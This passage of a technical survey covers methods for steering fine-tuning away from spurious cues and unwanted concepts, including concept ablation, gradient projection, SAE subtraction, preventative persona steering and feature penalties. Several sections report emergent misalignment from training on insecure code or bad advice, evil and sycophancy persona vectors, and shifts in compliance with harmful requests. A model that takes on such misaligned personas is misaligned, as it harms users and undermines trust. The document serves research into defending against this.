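It is less obvious why the benefit should last after step 4, when the model can read the cue again. Plain gradient descent changes a weight matrix *M* that reads the activation z′ by a sum of terms δz′ᵀ, where δ is the error signal at the matrix's output. Because z′ is at right angles to *w*, each term multiplied by *w* gives zero, so the updates leave *Mw*, the matrix's response to the concept, as it was in the pretrained model. That model had no particular tendency to map the word to the answer "positive". Real training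 only approximates this, because common optimisers rescale each weight's update separately and many other layers lie between the projection and the answer.

The projection rules out one solution but doesn't determine which of the others the model learns. If long reviews also tended to be positive, the model could rely on length instead. It could also recover the cue from another direction, and detecting this takes separate tests.

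Later layers can also restore the removed component. For this reason, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which applies the same formula to an already trained model, projects its direction out at all 80 layers. This cut derailed responses from 21 to 9 out of 50 on one half of the test items and from 23 to 5 on the other. Projecting out a random direction instead left 19 and 23 derailed responses, respectively. Any study of removal needs a control like this, because deleting part of an activation can change a model's behaviour regardless of what that part represents.

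### Two tasks with a perfect cue

Casademunt and colleagues built two tasks in which the spurious feature predicts the correct answer in every training example, so reweighting the examples cannot help. In the first, the model completes a sentence with the grammatically correct pronoun, but in training that pronoun also always matches the gender stereotype of a profession. In the second, each prompt contains two multiple-choice questions on different topics, such as sports and sentiment, and the model should answer one and ignore the other. Both questions have the same correct option during training, so the data don't show which question the model should answer.

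The test data invert the correlation, so these results measure performance under a distribution shift, though an artificial one. A model that follows the spurious feature scores close to 0%, compared with 50% for guessing. After ordinary fine-tuning, models followed the spurious feature on the pronoun task and on most of the question pairs. CAFT raised accuracy in some cases from near 0% to near 100%. SAE latents worked better than principal components on these tasks.

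Casademunt and colleagues report that the method eliminated the gender correlation and succeeded in 10 of the 16 two-question scenarios. Another workshop version, *Steering Fine Tuning with Targeted Concept Ablation*, reports 13 successes in 17 cases across both tasks, well above the result for ablating random latents. If the seventeenth case is the pronoun task, the first version had 11 successes in 17, so the two versions presumably differ in their runs or in how they define success. Across the two versions, the method failed in roughly a quarter to a third of the cases.

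CAFT failed on a task where the model had to distinguish questions about subject-verb agreement from questions about pronouns, because nobody could find latents that responded to one and not the other. Even with a direction for each concept, projecting out the unwanted one would have damaged the wanted one. If the two directions had a cosine of 0.9, for example, removing the first would leave only 44% of the length of the second (√(1 − 0.9²)). CAFT needs the wanted and unwanted concepts to be separable inside the model, and they may well not be when the model confuses them.

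### Insecure code without the misaligned persona

The third task is emergent misalignment from insecure code. It also tests behavior under distribution shift, because the test questions have nothing to do with code. Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, and found principal components and SAE latents that activated on text about crime, violence or secrets. Removing these principal components during training cut misalignment 18-fold in Qwen and 6-fold in Mistral, and both models still learned to write insecure code. Removing the SAE latents also reduced misalignment, but by less.

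These ratios are rough. Casademunt and colleagues give a tenfold reduction as their headline figure, and the base rate is low. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) cites a rate of 4.7% from the original study of that Qwen model. An 18-fold reduction from 4.7% would leave about one misaligned answer in 400, so a few more or fewer would change the ratio a lot.

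The controls are more persuasive. A model that learns less from the insecure code might also become less misaligned, so Casademunt and colleagues trained some models on fewer examples for comparison. At the same level of code vulnerability, the CAFT models were much less misaligned than these. Removing components that a researcher had chosen by interpreting them also worked better than removing random or top-ranked ones, so interpretation helped, although automated labelling didn't match a human reader.

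Two studies from 2026 repeat the experiment but find the direction in other ways. Drake and Eberstadt trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. They used the difference in mean activations between misaligned and aligned answers as the direction, which required examples of the bad behaviour but no search through components. Projecting it out during training reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6% (from 38 to about 13 out of 800), while projecting out a random direction gave 4.4%. The model kept most of the narrow skill, writing insecure code 8.0% of the time, against 10.4% with the random direction. They ran each condition once.

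The misalignment Drake and Eberstadt were fixing also depended on the training method. When they updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, the same data produced only 0.3% misaligned answers, but full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced about 22%.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) extracts the direction from the model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same response twice, first after a system prompt describing a reckless speaker and then after one describing a careful speaker. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the speaker described in the prompt. Four domains, including code and medical advice, gave largely overlapping subspaces. Projecting out the resulting subspace while the model trained on bad advice reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0.0%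 over 83 test prompts. Projecting out a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%.

That is a stronger result than CAFT's, but the model's score for following the narrow bad advice it was being trained to give also fell, from 0.902 to 0.000 on a scale that ends at 1. Nadaf points out that both measurements come from the same alignment score, so anything that improves all the answers must also lower this score. Still, giving reckless advice on one subject is probably part of being a reckless adviser, and a model that can't represent that character may be unable to learn the task. Writing insecure code seems to depend less on the character. I expect removal to work well only when the model can do the wanted task without the unwanted concept.

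The timing of the projection also mattered. Projecting the same subspace out of an already fine-tuned model during generation removed only 36% of the misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt reduced misalignment from 21% to 10% by ablating the direction in a model already trained on bad medical advice.

These percentages cannot be compared across studies. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that the usual evaluation depends heavily on its small set of questions, the choice of judge and the thresholds, and can count a loss of ability as misalignment. They also find, over 8 models and 13 datasets, that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. A low rate after ablation could therefore hide one type of bad behaviour that persists. The safest comparison is between the ablated model and its own random control.

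### Blocking the activation or the gradient

CAFT hides the concept from later layers and stops the gradient from flowing through the concept's direction. Casademunt and colleagues later tested these effects separately on their two insecure-code models. One variant subtracted the projection but treated it as a constant when computing gradients, so it hid the concept without blocking the gradient. This worked nearly as well as the full method in one model but didn't reduce misalignment at all in the other, where blocking only the gradient gave most of the full method's benefit. The researchers have no explanation for the difference.

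This matters because hiding a concept can do harm if the task needs it, which is why Gilligan-Lee and colleagues act on the gradient alone. Their method, GRASP, doesn't need a labelled direction either. It first fine-tunes the model naively with LoRA and takes each weight matrix's learned update. The top pair of singular vectors of that update gives the single strongest pattern the matrix has learned: an input direction *v* that it reads and an output direction *u* that it writes. GRASP then discards the first run, starts training again, and at every step replaces the gradient *g* with

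g′ = g − (uᵀgv) uvᵀ

The correction only prevents the matrix from learning to write *u* in response to *v*. The matrix can still learn to use *v* for something else, and any connection between *v* and *u* in the pretrained model stays in place.

In a 32-billion-parameter coding model fine-tuned on insecure code, GRASP removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's task performance. In a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model trained on bad medical advice, it cut misalignment about fivefold. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also trained a model on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit. The model's answers to unrelated political questions also shifted right, and GRASP reduced this shift by more than half while improving the financial advice. All three tests use questions outside the training topic.

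GRASP's weak point is the step that identifies the spurious pattern. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the top singular vectors recover the spurious factor, but only if it pushes the weights in the same direction on every example, the task is varied, and the spurious push is much larger than the task's. A persona shared by the whole dataset meets these conditions, but the review cue may not, because learning to read opinions could easily produce a larger update than learning the cue. GRASP would then block the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend looking at the vectors before removing anything, which brings back the human judgement the method was meant to avoid.

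In Nadaf's experiments, projecting the persona subspace out of the weight gradient left the misalignment rate at 26.6%, against 26.7% without the projection. This seems to conflict with GRASP, but the reason may be that Nadaf's subspace came from activations, while GRASP takes its directions from an actual weight update. Nadaf reports that the activation subspace, when carried over to the weights, overlaps with the misalignment direction there about as much as expected by chance. When Nadaf instead blocked training along weight directions taken from already misaligned models, a measure of the preference for misaligned answers fell by 0.541, against 0.149 for random directions. The evidence for that difference is borderline, and the model also lost much of its ability to portray a bad character on request. Still, the results suggest that a direction that works for reading a concept may be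 useless for controlling how the weights learn it.

### Subtracting only what the SAE has identified

Mu and Chen's method for hospital notes, CAST, removes less than CAFT does. If *a* is the activation at a token, *zⱼ* the strength of latent *j* there and *dⱼ* the latent's direction, CAST computes

a′ = a − Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

where the sum runs over the latents labelled as artefacts. To see the difference, take the earlier activation (2, 1) and direction (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the SAE gives the latent a strength of 1.5. CAST subtracts (0.9, 1.2) and leaves (1.1, −0.2), which still has a strength of 0.5 along the direction. A projection would have removed that remainder. It would also have removed the component from tokens where the latent is silent and some other concept happens to point partly the same way. CAST leaves those tokens alone, along with everything the SAE fails to reconstruct. This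 protects clinical evidence, but may leave some of the artefact behind.

Mu and Chen's method differs from CAFT in two more ways. It freezes every layer up to the one with the SAE, so the earlier layers can't learn to encode an artefact in a new way. It also keeps the subtraction on in the finished model, so the network doesn't have to learn to ignore the artefacts unaided.

The CAST experiments used 49,832 discharge notes from intensive-care patients, with about 1,830 deaths within 30 days. The models were ClinicalBERT, which processes up to 512 tokens at a time, and Clinical-Longformer, which processes up to 4,096. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted deaths that were real) and recall (the share of real deaths that the model predicted). AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a patient who died than to one who survived. Unlike F1, it doesn't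 depend on the score above which the model predicts death.

With the threshold fixed at 0.5, CAST beat ordinary fine-tuning on F1 in all eight comparisons at layers 8 and 11, sometimes by a wide margin. Clinical-Longformer at layer 8 went from 0.203 to 0.323. But much of this comes from where the scores happen to fall relative to 0.5. When Mu and Chen chose the threshold for each model on validation data, the differences were smaller and CAST lost in two of the eight. TopK and Matryoshka are two types of SAE:

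| Model, layer | Tuned F1: ordinary | TopK | Matryoshka | AUROC: ordinary | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.294 | 0.300 | 0.293 | 0.832 | 0.858 | 0.838 |
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.261 | 0.270 | 0.292 | 0.825 | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 11 | 0.329 | 0.341 | 0.276 | 0.867 | 0.874 | 0.864 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 8 | 0.279 | 0.309 | 0.307 | 0.856 | 0.852 | 0.853 |

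Mu and Chen also resampled the test notes 10,000 times to see which gains could be due to chance. None of the eight differences in tuned F1 was significant at the 5% level, but four of the AUROC gains were, three of them for ClinicalBERT. For Clinical-Longformer, ordinary fine-tuning had a higher AUROC than either SAE at layer 8, and than Matryoshka at layer 11. F1 at the fixed threshold also fell clearly at layer 4, from 0.294 to 0.231 for ClinicalBERT with Matryoshka and from 0.275 to 0.243 for Clinical-Longformer with TopK.

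All these runs used a single random seed, and resampling the test notes doesn't measure how much the result would change with another seed. One of the paper's checks suggests that F1 is fragile. For ClinicalBERT at layer 11, halving the number of latents that may be active per token lowered F1 from 0.296 to 0.257, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning at 0.260. AUROC was more stable, staying between 0.850 and 0.858 across five SAE settings, compared with 0.832 for ordinary fine-tuning.

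Mu and Chen also tested whether the choice of latents matters. They blocked the same number of latents in two versions of ClinicalBERT, artefacts in one and mortality-related concepts in the other. Blocking artefacts improved F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve, while blocking mortality concepts lowered both. The gain therefore depends on which latents are blocked. But blocking useful evidence was likely to hurt anyway, and a fairer control would have blocked the same number of randomly chosen latents that were neither artefacts nor related to mortality.

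Most importantly, Mu and Chen did not test CAST at a new hospital, which is the change it is meant to prepare models for, so whether it helps there is unknown. The training and test notes all come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Mu and Chen also ran the trained models on 42,548 older notes from the same hospital, which have different templates and come from an earlier records system, but they say that this is not a distribution-shift test. On these notes, the best CAST variant had a higher F1 than ordinary fine-tuning in each of the four settings, though at layer 8 of Clinical-Longformer all the variants again had a lower AUROC.

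### Adding the concept instead

Preventative steering does the opposite of removal: it adds the unwanted concept during training. Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2025 along with persona vectors, which are concept directions for character traits such as evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or a tendency to hallucinate (to make things up). Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe the procedure for evil. The model answers the same questions under an "evil" and a "helpful" system prompt, and a language model acting as judge keeps only the questions where both prompts had the intended effect. The persona vector *e* is the difference in means between the two sets of answers. During fine-tuning, the developer adds a multiple of it at the chosen layer:

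h′ = h + αe

A simplified example shows why this could work. Suppose the training data are easiest to fit when the activation has a strength of 3 along the trait's direction, and the original model supplies 0. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights learn to supply all 3. If the developer adds 2 during training, the weights learn to supply only 1, which remains after the developer stops adding. If the developer subtracts 2, the weights learn to supply 5, and the finished model has more of the trait than it would after ordinary fine-tuning. If the developer projects out the direction, whatever the weights supply along it has no effect, so training doesn't push the weights to supply any.

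Drake and Eberstadt observed the reversal when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice and steered it away from the misaligned persona during training. The misalignment rate, averaged over three seeds, rose from 24% to 50%. Weaker steering in one of those seeds produced a smaller rise, and random vectors of the same size did not raise the rate. Subtracting a bad trait during training could therefore make a model worse.

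They conclude that removing the direction can backfire when the training data are openly harmful. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that subtracting a fixed vector can backfire, which isn't the same as projecting the direction out. When Nadaf projected the direction out while training on openly bad advice, misalignment fell to zero. Nadaf notes that a signed push, such as subtracting a vector, gives the optimiser something to compensate for. But the two experiments also differ in model size and training method, and nobody has yet compared the operations directly.

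Unlike projection, adding a fixed vector changes every example in the same way, so it can only stand in for something all the examples share, such as a persona or a tone. The cue word in the reviews is useful to the model because it appears in some reviews and not others. Adding the cue direction to all of them would leave that difference in place, and the model could still learn from it. Removal is therefore the more sensible choice for a cue that varies with the label. The tests of preventative steering described here all concern traits.

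#### Effects on traits and general ability

The best result so far comes from teaching a model new facts, which is useful but may also train the model to state things it is uncertain about. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each phrased in 20 ways. They compared adding the hallucination vector during training with subtracting it afterward, in each case using just enough to return hallucination to its original level.

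Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. With preventative steering, accuracy reached 79%, 14 percentage points lower, and with steering after training it reached only 37%. Preventative steering preserved scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while steering after training lowered them substantially. The questions about the facts were rewordings of what the model had studied, so accuracy on them is close to in-distribution. Hallucination was measured on separate questions.

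Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering on medical data that didn't cause any of the traits. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero, with almost no change in MMLU scores. That fits the simple example. If the data require no change and the developer adds 2, the weights learn to supply −2. This side effect may be welcome, but it shows that preventative steering changes the model even when the data don't cause the traits.

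A later audit found weaker suppression. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three models on data meant to produce sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the traits to between 89% and 100%. They then repeated the training with the persona vector added at increasing strengths. They also measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from a test set called HarmBench. The table gives the trait level at the greatest strength, and the change in harmful compliance from no steering to that strength:

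| Model | Sycophancy left | Harmful compliance, sycophancy runs | Hallucination left | Harmful compliance, hallucination runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% → 14% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% → 48% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

General ability changed little, with MMLU varying by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of runs, and the text stayed coherent. But most of the trait usually remained. The results probably differ from Chen and Arditi's partly because Chen and Arditi steered at every layer, while Tang and colleagues steered at one. The training data also differed, and data built to display a trait in nearly every answer reinforce it much more strongly than a list of facts does.

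Oddly, the hallucination vector changed refusals of harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination. Tang and colleagues suspect that training on hallucinated answers had weakened the model's refusals, and that the steering mostly counteracted this. For sycophancy, the changes were small, and their direction depended on the model and the safety test. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes may be noise. The large changes are less likely to be noise, and they would not have shown up in MMLU or the trait score.

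Kaczér and colleagues compared preventative steering with other defences on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment, covering code, law, medicine and security. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the steering prevented broad misalignment very well and kept the answers coherent. It also made the model worse at learning the narrow behaviour in the dataset, much as removal did in Nadaf's experiment. This may be a drawback for companies that offer fine-tuning, because some customers have legitimate reasons to train a model on odd or unpleasant material.

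In reinforcement learning, where the model is trained on its own outputs according to a reward, adding the evil vector could stop the model from learning the task at all. A plausible explanation is that the altered model has to produce good answers itself before it can be rewarded for them, and the added persona may keep it from ever doing so. In supervised fine-tuning, the training data supplies the right answers however the developer alters the activations.

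## Penalising unwanted internal features in the training loss

Projecting a concept out of the activations is all or nothing, because the later layers never receive it while training runs. A concept penalty P, added to the task loss with a weight λ, instead lets training trade the concept against the task:

L = L_task + λP

The penalty P can measure the concept's activation, the classifier's use of it, or its change from the pretrained model. Suppose the cue word's activation is 3 in the pretrained review model, and ordinary fine-tuning raises it to 5. A squared penalty on activation starts at 3² = 9, because the pretrained model already represents the word, and rises to 5² = 25. A squared penalty on change starts at 0 and rises to (5 − 3)² = 4. A penalty on use depends only on the classifier's weights, so it is 0 if the classifier gives the cue direction no weight, however large the activation.

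An activation penalty suits a concept that should not be present at all. It is too broad for a cue word, since the model has to read the word to understand the sentence. A penalty on use comes closer to what the developer of the review model wants, but it is simple to compute only when a single layer of weights reads the activation. In a full model many layers read it, and measuring use requires an attribution. Under a penalty on change, a new classifier can start relying on the cue at its original strength of 3 without incurring any penalty.

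### Penalising the classifier's weights

Wu and colleagues penalise a classifier's use of the latents they had labelled unintended. They leave Mistral-7B-Instruct unchanged, take the activation *x* at the last token of a text from layer 16 of 32, and train a logistic regression with weights θ on it. They first subtract every unintended latent that fires, where *wⱼ* is the direction of latent *j*:

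x₊ = x − Σⱼ ReLU(x·wⱼ) wⱼ

They then train the classifier on x₊ with the loss

L = cross-entropy + β Σⱼ |θ·wⱼ|

The sum runs over the unintended latents, and β plays the role of λ. The penalty discourages weights that point in particular directions. With weights θ = (1, 2), one direction w = (0.6, 0.8) and β = 0.1, the overlap is 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2 and the penalty is 0.22. For the weights (2, −1.5), the penalty is zero because 2 × 0.6 − 1.5 × 0.8 = 0. Weight decay penalises the squared length of the weights regardless of their direction, so it is higher for the second set of weights (6.25) than for the first (5).

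Wu and colleagues argue that the penalty is useful even after the subtraction, because a removed feature can still have an effect through features that correlate with it. For example, deleting gender from a job application does little to hide it if the applicant's name is Alice. The penalty also covers an unwanted latent that was missed during labelling, provided its direction is similar to one on the list.

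The subtraction itself also leaves traces. When x·w is negative, ReLU returns zero and nothing is subtracted. Overlapping directions cause the double subtraction described earlier. In that example, the strength along (0.6, 0.8) went from 2 to −1.2, so a classifier could still read the concept with its sign reversed.

An older penalty, from fairness research, is the covariance between the classifier's predictions and the unwanted feature. Wu and colleagues reject it because SAE latents fire rarely. Estimating a latent's average strength to within a tenth of its standard deviation, with 95% confidence, requires (1.96/0.1)² ≈ 384 texts on which it fires. If it fires on 1% of texts, that means about 38,400 texts, more than most classification datasets contain. The overlap θ·w can be computed without this estimate.

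#### Three tasks, two with a change of dataset

For two of the three tasks, Wu and colleagues trained classifiers on HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and tested them on other datasets. They tested the toxicity classifier on ToxicChat, a set of 2,853 real user queries, and the human preference classifier on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of conversations. Both are real dataset shifts, although nobody has isolated which features changed. The third task was to distinguish pneumonia from upper respiratory infection. The training and test data for this diagnosis classifier both come from Dxy, a set of 529 conversations between patients and doctors, so the result is in-distribution.

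The table gives percentages averaged over six random seeds. Every trained classifier in it also used early stopping, which keeps the version with the best accuracy on held-out training data.

| Method | ToxicChat, F1 | RewardBench, accuracy | Dxy, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping only | 41.0 | 69.0 | 63.2 |
| Dropout | 41.4 | 69.1 | 64.7 |
| Weight decay | 42.7 | 69.2 | 63.9 |
| Focal loss | 41.3 | 68.1 | 64.7 |
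| Label smoothing | 40.4 | 69.0 | 65.2 |
| Spectral regularization | 44.8 | 71.5 | 64.2 |
| Subtraction and penalty | 50.4 | 72.4 | 68.2 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 33.7 | 60.8 | 49.1 |

Dropout sets random inputs to zero during training, focal loss gives more weight to examples the classifier predicts poorly, and label smoothing replaces fully certain labels with slightly uncertain ones. Spectral regularisation limits how much the weights can amplify an input.

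The ToxicChat gain of 5.6 points over the best alternative is the most convincing result. For a classifier with a single weight vector, spectral regularization and weight decay both penalise the length of that vector, so the gap of about 2 points between them on ToxicChat and RewardBench probably reflects tuning. The ToxicChat gain is well above 2 points, but the RewardBench gain is only 1 point. On Dxy, the penalised classifier's F1 had a standard deviation of 6.1 points across seeds, about twice its lead.

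On the ToxicChat queries, chain-of-thought prompting, in which Mistral itself reasons in words before answering, had a lower F1 score than every trained classifier, although its accuracy was higher than the penalised classifier's (89.4% against 75.6%). F1 is the better measure here because only 7.33% of the queries are toxic, so a filter that never flagged anything would be 92.7% accurate.

The penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Subtraction without it gave an F1 of 40.8 on ToxicChat, no better than early stopping, and lost about 1.5 points on RewardBench. Skipping the SAE's extra training on task data lowered the ToxicChat score by only 1 point, but it reduced F1 on Dxy to 63.3, the same as early stopping alone.

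Wu and colleagues did not test a penalty on randomly chosen latents. Their SAE has 65,536 latents, and Mistral's activations have 4,096 dimensions. If the list of unintended latents is long enough to span the activation space, no classifier can avoid all of them, and the penalty also shrinks the weights in general. Some of the gain could then come from ordinary regularization. The weak results for weight decay count against this explanation, but penalizing a random list of the same length would settle the question.

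### Keeping a model in one language

An activation penalty makes more sense when the concept should not appear in the output at all. For example, multilingual models sometimes slip into a language the user didn't ask for, such as by inserting a few Chinese characters into a Thai answer. *SASFT* (Deng, Wan et al., 2025) trains models not to do this by penalising SAE latents specific to one language.

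To find those latents, they subtracted each latent's average activation on text in other languages from its average on text in one language, and picked the latents with the largest difference. In the models they examined, the Chinese latent's activation rose over the tokens just before an unexpected switch to Chinese. Subtracting the latent's direction at the last of those tokens made switches rarer, and adding it to answers that had contained no Chinese caused switches. Doing the same with an English latent had little effect. These interventions are stronger evidence than a label because they show that the latent affects the behaviour.

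Editing activations in the finished model would also have reduced the switching, but Deng and colleagues found that it took large edits, which can damage other abilities. They therefore added this penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

P = Σₛ max(0, fₛ(x) − α)

The sum runs over the top two latents for the unwanted language in each of the last two layers, and P is averaged only over tokens from training texts in other languages. Here fₛ(x) is the latent's pre-activation (its value before ReLU), and α is the average pre-activation, measured beforehand on text in the same language as *x*.

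The threshold matters because that average can be negative. Suppose a Chinese latent averages −2 on Thai text. A token at −0.5 then receives a penalty of 1.5, even though the latent is inactive, and a token at −3 receives none. With a threshold of 0, neither token would be penalised, because the penalty would apply only when the latent was active. In tests on two models, the zero threshold usually did worse. In one case it raised the share of responses that switched to Russian from 0.57% to 0.90%, while the measured threshold cut it to 0.22%.

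The experiments covered five models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, three unwanted languages (Chinese, Russian and Korean) and two sizes of training set, giving 30 comparisons. SASFT achieved a reduction of more than 50% in 23 of them, including one complete elimination. The other seven reductions ranged from 19% to 47%, so the headline claim of a consistent reduction of more than 50% is overstated.

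The test involves a shift in the mix of languages. In the runs on Chinese, the fine-tuning data had 50,000 or 100,000 examples each in English and Chinese but only 1,000 each in Arabic, Thai and Vietnamese, the languages of the test prompts. Deng and colleagues measured how often a response contained any character from the unwanted script, not whether the response was right. They chose the three languages because their scripts are easy to recognise, so the test could not detect a switch from English to French.

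Before the penalty, stray characters appeared in 0.05% to 3.45% of responses. The lowest rate is about 14 out of 27,568 responses. Some of the large percentages are therefore based on only a few cases, and the pattern across models is more reliable than any one figure.

Deng and colleagues also tried a penalty that lowers the predicted probability of every token in the unwanted language, which requires no interpretability. SASFT beat it in all 30 comparisons. This is the most useful comparison in the paper because both methods received the same information about which language to avoid. SASFT also beat reinforcement learning with a reward for staying in the right language in 28 of 30 comparisons, although the paper describes SASFT as better throughout.

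General ability changed little on average. Deng and colleagues mention six multilingual benchmarks but report scores on seven, covering knowledge, coding, translation, common sense, logic, instruction following and mathematics. With the smaller Chinese training set, 19 of the 35 scores (five models on seven benchmarks) were higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, 15 were lower and one was the same. The largest gain was 4.1 points and the largest loss was 2.9.

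Scores fell further in other settings. With Russian as the target and the larger training set, Gemma-2-9B's translation score fell from 30.5 to 22.9. Qwen3-8B's translation score fell by 3.9 and 4.6 points in the two Korean settings. Translation sometimes requires the model to change language on purpose, so the penalty may have caused these drops. They could also be noise, because some scores for the comparison methods moved by more than 10 points.

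Language is probably close to the best case for this approach. Every text has an obvious label, and the concept is so distinct that SAEs of different sizes and sparsity learn similar latents for it. The top Chinese and Korean latents from six SAEs for the same model mostly had cosine similarities above 0.85 with one another. The poor agreement between Jedryszek and Crook's small SAEs suggests that most concepts are not represented this consistently.

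### Penalising change from the pretrained model

A developer may want fine-tuning to roughly preserve the pretrained model's representations of concepts. The penalty then compares how strongly each latent activates in the model being trained and in the original, given the same input. SAE-FT (2026) uses this approach to fine-tune CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions.

CLIP is a natural model for testing a penalty on change during fine-tuning. Without any fine-tuning, it can classify an image by comparing it with the name of each class. It does this fairly well on the standard shift benchmarks, which show familiar classes as sketches, paintings or photographs from new sources. Fine-tuning on ordinary photographs raises accuracy on similar photographs but often lowers it on these benchmarks, so a penalty on change could preserve accuracy the model already has.

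A text classifier may have much less to protect, because Mistral's prompted answers, without any training, were worse than those of every trained classifier on both of the shifted datasets in Wu and colleagues' table. The shifts also differ. A sketch of a dog lacks the colour and texture a model might have relied on, while the reviews on the second website contain the same cue word with the opposite meaning. CLIP also summarises an image in one vector, whereas a language model computes a new activation for every token it writes, and many of those must change for it to learn a new style or task. For the cue word, the main worry is the gap described earlier, because the pretrained model already represents the word and a new classifier can use that representation unchanged.

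### Penalising gates on weight updates

The internal quantity in FiLoRA is neither an activation nor a latent. Chung, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FiLoRA*, regulate gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that scale groups of LoRA weight updates. The models take text together with images, audio or video, and each group of updates is meant to handle one kind of evidence, such as meaning, visual appearance or background. A small network reads an instruction *I*, for example to focus on the plot and ignore the poster's colours, and sets the gates. Each weight matrix becomes

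W′ = W + Σₖ γₖ(I) ΔWₖ

where ΔWₖ is the update for group *k* and γₖ its gate. An optional penalty, Σₖ aₖγₖ(I), nudges the gates in the intended direction, with aₖ = 1 for a group the instruction wants suppressed, −1 for one it wants used and 0 for the rest. If the appearance gate is at 0.8 and the plot gate at 0.6, the instruction above gives a penalty of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which falls as the first gate closes and the second opens.

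The model seems to learn mostly from the labels. When the instruction favours spurious evidence, Chung and colleagues replace the true label with a proxy, which is the answer a large model gave when told to use only that evidence. The proxies agree with the true labels in 59% to 68% of cases, so the model learns to give different answers under different instructions. The instruction enters through the gates. Chung and colleagues call the gate penalty weak and report no comparison with and without it, so its effect is unknown.

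Their main measures describe control rather than accuracy. One is how far a gate moves when the instruction changes from using a kind of evidence to ignoring it, which averaged 0.35 to 0.47 across three datasets of film genres and acted emotions. Another is how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in a gate. Under instructions to focus on the proper evidence, sensitivity was 0.184 for the gates tied to that evidence and 0.071 for the spurious gates. Under instructions to ignore the proper evidence, it was 0.069 for the proper gates and 0.153 for the spurious ones.

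Chung and colleagues measured robustness partly by "decision stability", the share of predictions that stay the same when they remove the spurious features from the input. FiLoRA scored higher than full fine-tuning, ordinary LoRA and prompting. But a model that labelled every film a drama would score 100%, so stability is evidence of robustness only alongside good accuracy. FiLoRA's accuracy also declined more gradually than that of the alternatives as the researchers suppressed more of the spurious features. This tests the models under distribution shift, but the shift is artificial because the researchers altered inputs from the same datasets.

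The protection also requires the user to know about the spurious cue and mention it in the instructions each time the model runs. Under neutral instructions, predictions of film genre were more sensitive to the spurious gates (0.16) than to the proper ones (0.11). Models trained with the penalties of Wu and colleagues or of Deng and colleagues don't need such instructions.

### Choosing the penalty weight

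The reviews give a case simple enough to solve exactly. Code the content as +1 or −1 and the cue as +1 or −1, and let a logistic classifier give them the weights *a* and *b*. The penalty is λ|b|, so only the use of the cue costs anything. Without a penalty, the best weights are the logarithms of the odds worked out earlier, a = ln 9 ≈ 2.2 and b = ln 19 ≈ 2.9. Since *b* is larger, the cue wins whenever the two conflict. Minimising the average penalised loss over the training reviews gives three ranges:

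| Penalty weight λ | What the classifier does | Accuracy, cue as in training | Accuracy, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Follows the cue in a conflict | 95% | 5% |
| 0.05 to 0.162 | Reads the cue but follows the content | 90% | 90% |
| Above 0.162 | Ignores the cue (b = 0) | 90% | 90% |

A penalty weight that is too small therefore leaves accuracy unchanged, even though *b* has already started to shrink. Weights in the middle range can be a little misleading, because the classifier's decisions are right but the cue still affects its confidence. The cue could then change the decision on a review whose content gives only weak evidence for either label.

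If the cue were right in every training review, the two thresholds would rise only to 0.10 and 0.18, so a penalty can work even when the training data has no counterexamples to reweight.

No penalty weight is too large in this example, because the penalty affects only the cue. Real directions mix the cue with other features. The difference in means from the original reviews, for instance, was c + 0.9s, which is mostly cue but includes a large share of opinion. A heavy penalty on that direction also restricts how the classifier can use opinions, and training may shrink all the classifier's weights to reduce the penalty. The signs of this are a rising task loss, predictions that drift towards 50%, and lower accuracy in all four groups, including those where the cue would have helped. In a model that writes text, too large a penalty weight is more likely to damage a related ability, as may have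 happened to translation in SASFT.

There is often a plateau between the two failures. Wu and colleagues varied β on the preference task, and accuracy stayed above 70% over a wide range. The best results were between 0.75 and 6, with the peak at 3. They also use the accuracy at that peak as their headline figure, so they appear to have chosen β by looking at RewardBench itself. A developer preparing for an unknown website can't do that. This choice probably did not affect the comparison much, given the plateau and that they also reported the best setting for dropout.

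Deng and colleagues searched penalty weights from 0.00005 to 0.01 and chose 0.0005 or 0.001, depending on the model. These values don't show whether their penalty was weaker than Wu and colleagues', because the right weight depends on the units of P. Where P is a sum, doubling the number of latents can double P.

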